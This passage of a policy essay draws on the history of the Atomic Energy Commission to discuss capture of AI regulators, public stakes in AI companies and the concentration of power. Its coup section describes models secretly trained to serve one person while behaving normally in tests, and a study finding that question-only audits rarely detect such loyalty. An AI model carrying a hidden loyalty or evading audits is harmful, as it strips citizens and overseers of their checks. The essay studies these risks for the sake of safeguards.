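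Power companies were interested but cautious, so the AEC offered them free research in its laboratories and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. The AEC was under pressure to show results. Many Democrats in Congress wanted the federal government to build reactors itself, and a 1956 bill for six public pilot plants narrowly failed.

#### The reactor on Lake Erie

In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that makes more fuel than it uses. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

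In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony in August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and would share it with its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. The permit required the company to answer the safety questions before running the reactor. The reactor began operating in the 1960s, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

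Congressional staff considered whether to split the AEC after this dispute. They advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit good people. Congress instead passed a law in 1957 that made the experts' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it wanted the government-backed accident insurance that the same law gave reactor owners.

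#### The cooling tests and the split

Reactor orders boomed in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its workload by about 600%. The new reactors were also much larger, and experts realised that if one lost its cooling water, the melting fuel might break through the building meant to contain it. Safety then depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water.

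Researchers in Idaho tested the idea on a small model in late 1970 and early 1971. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the test did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. It had also been moving money from safety research on existing reactors to its favourite project, the breeder reactor.

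Outsiders forced the AEC to change. In July 1971, in a case brought by environmentalists, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". A new chairman, James Schlesinger, declined to appeal, and told the industry that October that the AEC would act as a referee and stop fighting the industry's battles. In 1973 the AEC asked for its roles to be legally separated. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate body, which soon became part of the new Energy Department, took over development.

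#### Whether the new regulator escaped capture

The split helped, but it did not end capture. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, President Carter's investigating commission found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an urgent inspection, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

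The split also did not protect the NRC from presidential pressure. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners before his term ended. Supporters of nuclear power reply that the NRC had become far too strict and needed a push from an elected president. Their complaint suggests that the industry, at least, never fully controlled the agency.

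Still, the staff who advised against the split in the 1950s were wrong about recruitment. By 2021 the NRC had nearly 2,900 employees. This is somewhat encouraging for a government worried about staffing a separate AI regulator, although the NRC did not have to compete with AI companies for nuclear engineers.

#### What it means for AI

Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's staff with careful early safety rules and do not describe its commissioners as corrupt. The commissioners believed in the programme and mostly decided doubtful cases in its favour. Nobody can yet test an advanced AI model as reliably as an engineer can test a pipe, so officials who both ran a public AI laboratory and judged its models would often face doubtful cases.

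However, private companies owned the Lake Erie reactor. The AEC favoured it because the commissioners had staked their reputation on the industry's success, which a government can do without owning anything. A government that has promised to beat China in AI has much the same conflict of interest when it decides whether to delay an American company's model. Even the name of America's testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, refers to both promoting AI and policing it.

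### The White House and CAISSI

The recent history of that unit, CAISI, shows how easily politicians can take control of an agency through appointments and orders. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House forced out the unit's new director in April 2026, then made the unit take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June told it to stop publishing its model assessments. The next director resigned after a few months.

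According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned in October to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, its head of science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the cyber director. An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to answer to it informally. CAISI still had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, at $10 million a year. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending more than half that amount on lobbying in a single quarter.

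Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress the unit's findings to please the industry. Defenders replied that being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, and a president is entitled to coordinate the executive branch. But if the White House did change a finding, outsiders would now have no published assessments to check for the change. An informal arrangement is also harder to challenge than a written order.

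The director's dismissal illustrates how hard it is to diagnose capture. Removing a former employee of a leading AI company could protect the unit from that company's influence. It could also punish the company for defying the president. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the unit's power, perhaps because it valued expert testing or because it preferred a friendly civilian tester to the security agencies.

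In a similar case during the COVID pandemic, the White House placed two political appointees with no public health background at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in June 2020 to control what the agency told the public, according to Associated Press' *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*. Officials there leaked this to reporters, and outside scientists had enough data of their own to question the government's claims. Far fewer people could check a secret test of an AI model.

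### The September accord

Companies can also capture a regulator in advance, by writing the rules it will later enforce. Critics see this in September's voluntary White House accord, which says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees much like those described in the accord. If Congress made these measures compulsory, newer companies and developers of open models would have to pay to set them up. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the leading laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

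The critics are probably right that the accord gives its signatories an advantage in writing the law. Several experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about earlier voluntary commitments, since legislators in a hurry may start from existing text. The critics' claim about competitors is weaker. An audit costs far less than training a frontier model, and Congress could exempt small developers, as Anthropic's own proposal does.

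Congress seems more likely to copy a text that requires too little. The accord sets no deadlines or penalties and doesn't name the auditors. A law based on it would be much weaker than the one Amodei has publicly asked for, but it would let Congress say it had dealt with the problem. Most of the interviewees feared something close to this in 2024.

OpenAI has also lobbied for protection from competition law when rival companies share information. Sharing could improve security, because companies would learn from one another's accidents, but it could also help them agree on prices or on how to treat newcomers. Congress could limit the protection to information about security incidents and require companies to show a regulator everything they share.

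### Kalash's warning about mixed roles

A state that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest even if nobody lobbies it. Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly act as a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firm barriers between these roles. A shareholder wants the company's value to rise, and a customer wants its supplier to keep operating, but a regulator may have to stop the company from selling its best product.

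The financial conflict of interest could be large. If the government held the 5% of OpenAI that the company discussed giving it, a safety order that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the state about $430 million, or 43 times CAISSI's annual budget. If the public received dividends from the stake, voters would also have a reason to oppose the order. Kalash thinks giving up a small stake could cost a company less than strict regulation or a forced break-up.

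Kalash proposes several barriers:

- A separate public fund would hold the shares, so that no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI would own them.
- The fund would have few votes or none. It would take no board seats, or would give them to independent people with a narrow financial duty.
- Agencies would buy AI through open competitions and keep records for auditors.
- The company would get no exemption from competition law, liability claims or safety rules, and no promise of a rescue if it failed.
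- Independent regulators and courts would enforce laws that apply to every company.

These barriers would make favouritism harder, but the fund and the regulator might still answer to the same president. The barriers would also remove most of the control that people hope to gain from public ownership, since a fund with half the votes, like the one in Sanders's bill, would break Kalash's rules. Kalash's aim is to share the profits and make the industry more legitimate, and a passive stake is enough for that.

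Kalash also suggests that companies receiving public support should deposit their safety documents with a third party in case the companies fail. That would be useful for security, but a government could require it by contract without owning any shares.

### Who could capture each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who could most easily capture it | How outsiders might notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
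| State that only regulates | Companies, through money, jobs and expertise; a president, through appointments | Lobbying records, complaints from rivals, lawsuits | New officials or a stricter law |
| Public laboratory with a separate regulator | Politicians, contractors and suppliers | The regulator's reports, if it can publish them | Replace the managers or cut the budget |
| Public laboratory that judges its own safety | The government of the day and the laboratory's own leaders | Leaks, dissenting officials or an accident | Split the agency |
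| Passive public stake | Companies that want protection; politicians who want dividends | Milder treatment of companies that the state partly owns | Sell the shares |

Companies have the most ways to capture a state that only regulates. They have put far more money into elections than the government gives its testing unit. But they do not all want the same thing, and honest successors to captured officials could enforce the law against them without first rebuilding anything. A president who captures the regulator still has to deal with companies that can complain in public and go to court.

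A public laboratory would have the advantage of not answering to shareholders, but politicians would have much more direct control over it, and its staff would have less freedom to object. Capture could also be hard to undo. Congress can sell shares or replace a regulator fairly quickly, but it would hesitate to close a laboratory that had cost $100 billion and employed thousands of people in several states. If the laboratory also judged its own safety, outsiders might learn of a problem as late as they learned of the AEC's cooling tests.

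The two jobs are therefore worth separating before a public laboratory opens. Congress took 18 years after the Lake Erie permit to split the AEC, and by then many of the reactors the agency had licensed were already running.

Some protections are useful whether or not the state builds AI. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, and stricter rules on officials who leave for industry jobs. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would curb the companies' influence, but it did help with the AEC. The 1957 law that made the safety panel's reports public cost almost nothing, and the AEC could no longer hide the panel's doubts about a reactor as it had in 1956. Congress could similarly require CAISI to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

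## Whether public development concentrates power

A state laboratory could give a president unchecked control over advanced AI, and a private laboratory could give a chief executive the same control. Voters can usually undo the capture of an agency by electing someone who replaces its officials. Concentration of power is harder to undo because nobody else can check the few people who hold it.

### How AI could help someone seize power

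The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that the research group Forethought published in April 2025. It starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. Someone who wants to stay in power after losing an election needs soldiers to hold the parliament, officials to keep the government running and engineers to operate its technology, and any of them may refuse.

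On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Several commanders did not carry out their orders. Within hours, 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

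Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make such people unnecessary:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader. A machine will refuse an unlawful order only if somebody has trained it to.
- Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person while it behaves normally in tests. If that model later helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
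- A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack, spread propaganda or design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

AI will probably change office work before military work, because it can already do much of what offices do, while no army has machines that could hold a parliament building without soldiers. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, note that officials who object can also alert the press or Congress, as happened with the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. An AI system built to guard government secrets would not alert anyone, and it could finish an unlawful task before a court had time to forbid it.

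Slow or disobedient officials can also do harm. An elected president has a fair claim to have lawful policies carried out, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could make the government more efficient and more responsive to voters. It is difficult to preserve the refusals that stop a coup while eliminating those that only delay routine work, such as issuing tax refunds.

### The head of government and the company chief

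A head of government already commands the army, the police and the tax office. Replacing their staff with obedient AI would remove the people who might object to the leader's orders. The leader could buy that AI from a company, so a state that only regulates AI faces this danger too.

A state laboratory would also give the country's leader control over training. A company that sells a model to the army decides how to train the model and may refuse to remove a safeguard. In a state laboratory, the leader could order the staff to remove a safeguard, such as a rule that the model must not help arrest legislators. The staff could refuse, resign or leak the order. But AI agents already do much of the work at leading laboratories, so the leader would need help from fewer and fewer people.

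A leader who controlled the laboratory might still want a model to be secretly loyal to them, to deceive generals and legislators who would object to an openly loyal army. Only a few people with access to the training data would need to know, and no rival's engineers would examine a classified model. The leader could even more easily keep the best model from everyone else. A company that withholds its best model loses sales, but a government can do so for years and cite national security.

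A chief executive starts much further from power than a head of government, with no soldiers or police. Replacing employees with obedient AI would remove people who might report wrongdoing, but the executive would still need a way to defeat the state. The most direct way would be to sell the army a model that is secretly loyal to the executive. The army could protect itself by buying from several companies and using one company's models to check another's.

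It would also need to see how each supplier had trained its model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a study from May 2026, found that auditors who could only question a model seldom detected a hidden loyalty, even when they knew whom the model served. Checks on the training data worked reliably. A regulator that tests only finished models could therefore easily miss a hidden loyalty.

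A company can also keep a powerful model to itself or a few partners. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic did this when it gave its Mythos model only to chosen partners through its Glasswing programme. The post goes too far in putting this in the same class as a coup, since the partners included many independent organisations with no common plan. But it is right that exclusive access can be dangerous even when the company means well. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model to protect them or to gain an advantage.

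### One project or several

A national project would remove the rivals that now limit each laboratory's power. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note, examines whether such a project would be worthwhile.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race, but the gain might be small because teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could slow several companies at once. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research.

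A public project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The West could get further ahead by pooling its chips, and a long lead would give it time to stop and test its models before the most dangerous steps. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had promised that the project would beat China might also find it hard to allow a pause, even with a long lead.

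A single government project would concentrate more power than separate companies do. It would have more chips and staff than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose its mistakes. It would also have no competitive reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker ones. Forethought notes that a president can work more closely with one project than with several. Separate companies keep some independence because a president's time is limited.

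The government could design the project to limit this power, for example by having it only train and test models while private companies adapt and sell them to the public. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such a rule would last. A company sells good models because it would otherwise lose customers to a rival, but a national project would share its models only for as long as its leaders kept to the policy. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

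They expect a single project to keep the model weights from criminals and weaker states, but perhaps not from China, which would try harder to steal them.

They conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very unsure. They acknowledge that the government may be unable to secure several laboratories, that regulation may fail to restrain the companies, and that China may lack the chips to speed up. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer developers, since each developer could make a fatal mistake.

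Hadshar and Davidson thought it feasible to regulate the race between Western companies, but the White House's September 2026 accord was voluntary and Congress had not made it law. The White House also took informal control of the government's own testing unit that year, which makes it harder to believe that a president would respect the checks inside a national project. This is the more worrying development, because Congress can still pass a law to regulate a handful of companies but would struggle to divide a national project that was already running.

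Hadshar and Davidson may also be right that good and bad versions of either arrangement differ more than the two arrangements do. They suggest that a central body approve each big increase in the size of the companies' training runs, which would control racing without merging the companies. If one company got far ahead, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would limit its lead, but it would also put dangerous weights in more places where thieves could try to steal them.

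These arguments do not apply to a public laboratory that competes with private ones. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends developing public, private and open models side by side so that no group depends entirely on another's AI. A public laboratory would help only if people outside the government could use its models. If it secretly had the best model in the world, it would concentrate power even if five private companies were still in business.

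### The power that companies already hold

Supporters of public ownership reply that power over AI is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. With so few suppliers, one faulty model could cause failures at many companies at once.

When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill, he objected to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding AI's future "with no democratic input" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, agree with the senator about the danger and consider the concentration of power, wealth and control among the industry's owners the most urgent risk AI poses.

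Voters can remove a president, but they can't dismiss the owner of an AI company, and sometimes the other shareholders can't either. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns a small part of Meta but controls most of its votes.

However, voters can limit what a company does without removing its owner. Their legislature can pass a law, and a court can enforce it, because the state, unlike the company, has police. A head of government who refused to leave office might have the police on their side. Elections are also a slow check on a laboratory that produces a new model every few months, whoever owns it.

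The comparison is less favourable to companies if power can become concentrated without a coup. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries, at human speed, will still work against vast AI workforces. An elite with such a workforce might get around them so easily that elections no longer mattered much. A few companies could more plausibly do this than occupy a parliament, for instance if legislators came to depend on the companies' AI for nearly all their technical analysis. A public laboratory that worked for the legislature as well as the president would help prevent that dependence.

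### Whether a company's refusal protects the public

Supporters of private development value a company's freedom to refuse the government and take it to court. Anthropic did both in its dispute with the Pentagon. A federal laboratory usually could not sue the federal government, because it would be part of that government. A laboratory owned by California could, as American states often do. Employees of a federal laboratory could challenge their own dismissals, but a court would be unlikely to let them decide how the army uses the laboratory's software.

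When companies refused in earlier disputes, the government got help from others. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to open the phone. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, and other companies took over the work. After the September 11 attacks, the telephone company Qwest refused to give the NSA its customers' call records, but AT&T and others cooperated with the agency's surveillance. In 2008 Congress gave the companies that had cooperated immunity from their customers' lawsuits.

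In each case, the government got much of what it wanted from someone else, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. A refusal would be a much stronger check if only one company had a good enough model, but that company would then have a dangerous amount of power. The refusals by Apple and by Google's staff started public arguments about what the government should be allowed to do. Qwest's refusal became public only years later because the request was secret.

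A company also can't object to a use it doesn't know about. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the supplier from keeping any data on how officials use its model. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude.

The government can also punish a company that refuses. Anthropic won one of its two supply chain cases and lost the other, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government needed to win only one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that officials may now be able to use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

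Anthropic could afford to lose its military business. A start-up that depended on one government contract would probably accept the government's terms, and the public might never hear of it. Even Anthropic complied when the government ordered it to suspend Fable 5, though the order's legal basis was doubtful. Private ownership does provide a check on the government, but it depends on the company being rich, willing to fight and aware of what the government is doing.

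### Sacks's warning about a central government AI

David Sacks, the former AI czar who later defended the order against Fable 5, warned against public ownership on 5 June 2026. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI even more. He wrote that it would "curate reality", and warned that it could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thought the United States might beat China in the AI race and still end up with a social credit system like the Chinese Communist Party's.

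Sacks partly blamed the heads of the AI companies, who he thought had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment. He said he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on them. But he feared that nationalisation would speed up the merging of companies and government that had already begun.

Sacks is right that these abuses would be worse if everyone relied on one AI system and the government ran it. Sanders's bill would leave the companies' AI systems separate but put directors chosen by the same commission on all their boards. A president who gained control of that commission could press every company to change its models' answers in the same way.

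The best reply is that most of these abuses depend on how a government uses AI, and it can buy the AI it needs. A state that owned no laboratory could still use private models to watch its citizens or decide who gets benefits. The US government already influences what the models it buys may say. An executive order requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought considers these good requirements, but under an executive order, someone who works for the president decides which answers are neutral. Laws on surveillance and benefits would protect people whether the government used a public model or a private one.

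Sanders and Schneier would also leave people a choice. They want a public option that companies have to match to win business, so someone who distrusted the government's model could use a company's, and vice versa. This argument holds only while the public model remains optional. If people had to use it to pay their taxes or claim a pension, the government would gain much of the power that Sacks fears.

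### Checks inside a state laboratory

A law creating a state laboratory could give people outside the laboratory power over it. Governments have tried several of the likely safeguards in intelligence and nuclear weapons work, which is also secret and tempting to misuse.

| Safeguard | Where the US has tried it | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature controls the budget | Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for searching personal data, in 2003 | The programme closed, but some of its research reportedly continued at the NSA |
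| Independent inspectors | Inspectors general in federal agencies since 1978 | The CIA's inspector criticised its secret interrogations in 2004; President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors in January 2025 |
| A special court for secret work | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court since 1978 | President Bush bypassed it after 2001; it later approved mass collection of phone records, which another court found illegal in 2015 |
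| Approval by several people | The two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons | It stops one officer from acting alone, but the president alone can order a launch |
| Powers that expire | Parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law of 2001 | Congress let some of them lapse in 2020 |

These safeguards have worked better against agencies than against presidents. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that Trump had dismissed the inspectors illegally, but did not reinstate them. O'Keefe and colleagues question whether inspectors can stay independent while the Supreme Court gives presidents more control over the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office might be safer because it works for Congress, although it has long had trouble getting access to intelligence agencies. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes independent bodies with the power to compel witnesses and documents, which would help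 if the president complied.

Congress's control of the budget is probably the strongest of these checks, but only if the laboratory needs new money every year. A public laboratory that sold access to its models might pay for itself. Congress could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to hand its income to the Treasury.

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave, and a state laboratory could do the same. But the American government's existing rules for its own use of AI are easy to undo. Forethought warns that the Pentagon could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any time. A president could also withdraw the order on truth-seeking AI. If Congress put such rules into a statute, the president would need Congress to agree to any change.

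Several other safeguards have been proposed but not implemented. One is law-following AI, a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, even from the president. Its supporters have not settled which laws the model should follow, or how sure it should be before it refuses. The South Korean commanders had a few hours to judge whether their orders were lawful. A model could fail in a real emergency if it refused too readily, and would help with a coup if it refused too rarely.

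Another proposal is to give Congress and the courts the same models as the president, so they could check the executive's work at the same speed. Congress stopped funding its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Forethought also wants agencies to keep full logs of how they use AI, and software to report suspicious behaviour automatically to a court or congressional committee. These reports could replace some of the warnings that human officials now give, provided the people who run the laboratory could not switch them off.

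The law could also require several officials, ideally including some who do not answer to the president, to approve any change to a model's rules. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national project could approve these changes. American courts would probably object to giving members of Congress a direct vote in running an executive laboratory, but the Senate could confirm the board's members.

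Foreign partners could also share the decisions, as in the allied project that Belfield proposes. In a later podcast, Forethought discusses an international AI project modelled on Intelsat, a satellite network that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 and owned jointly. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed some of the partners' votes. Intelsat shows that a leading country can accept such a limit, although advanced AI would give it much more reason to break the agreement than a satellite network did.

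Nobody has yet combined these safeguards into a finished plan for a state laboratory that its leaders could not misuse. Forethought wants someone to write one soon, because a government will probably start such a project in a crisis and use whatever plan already exists.
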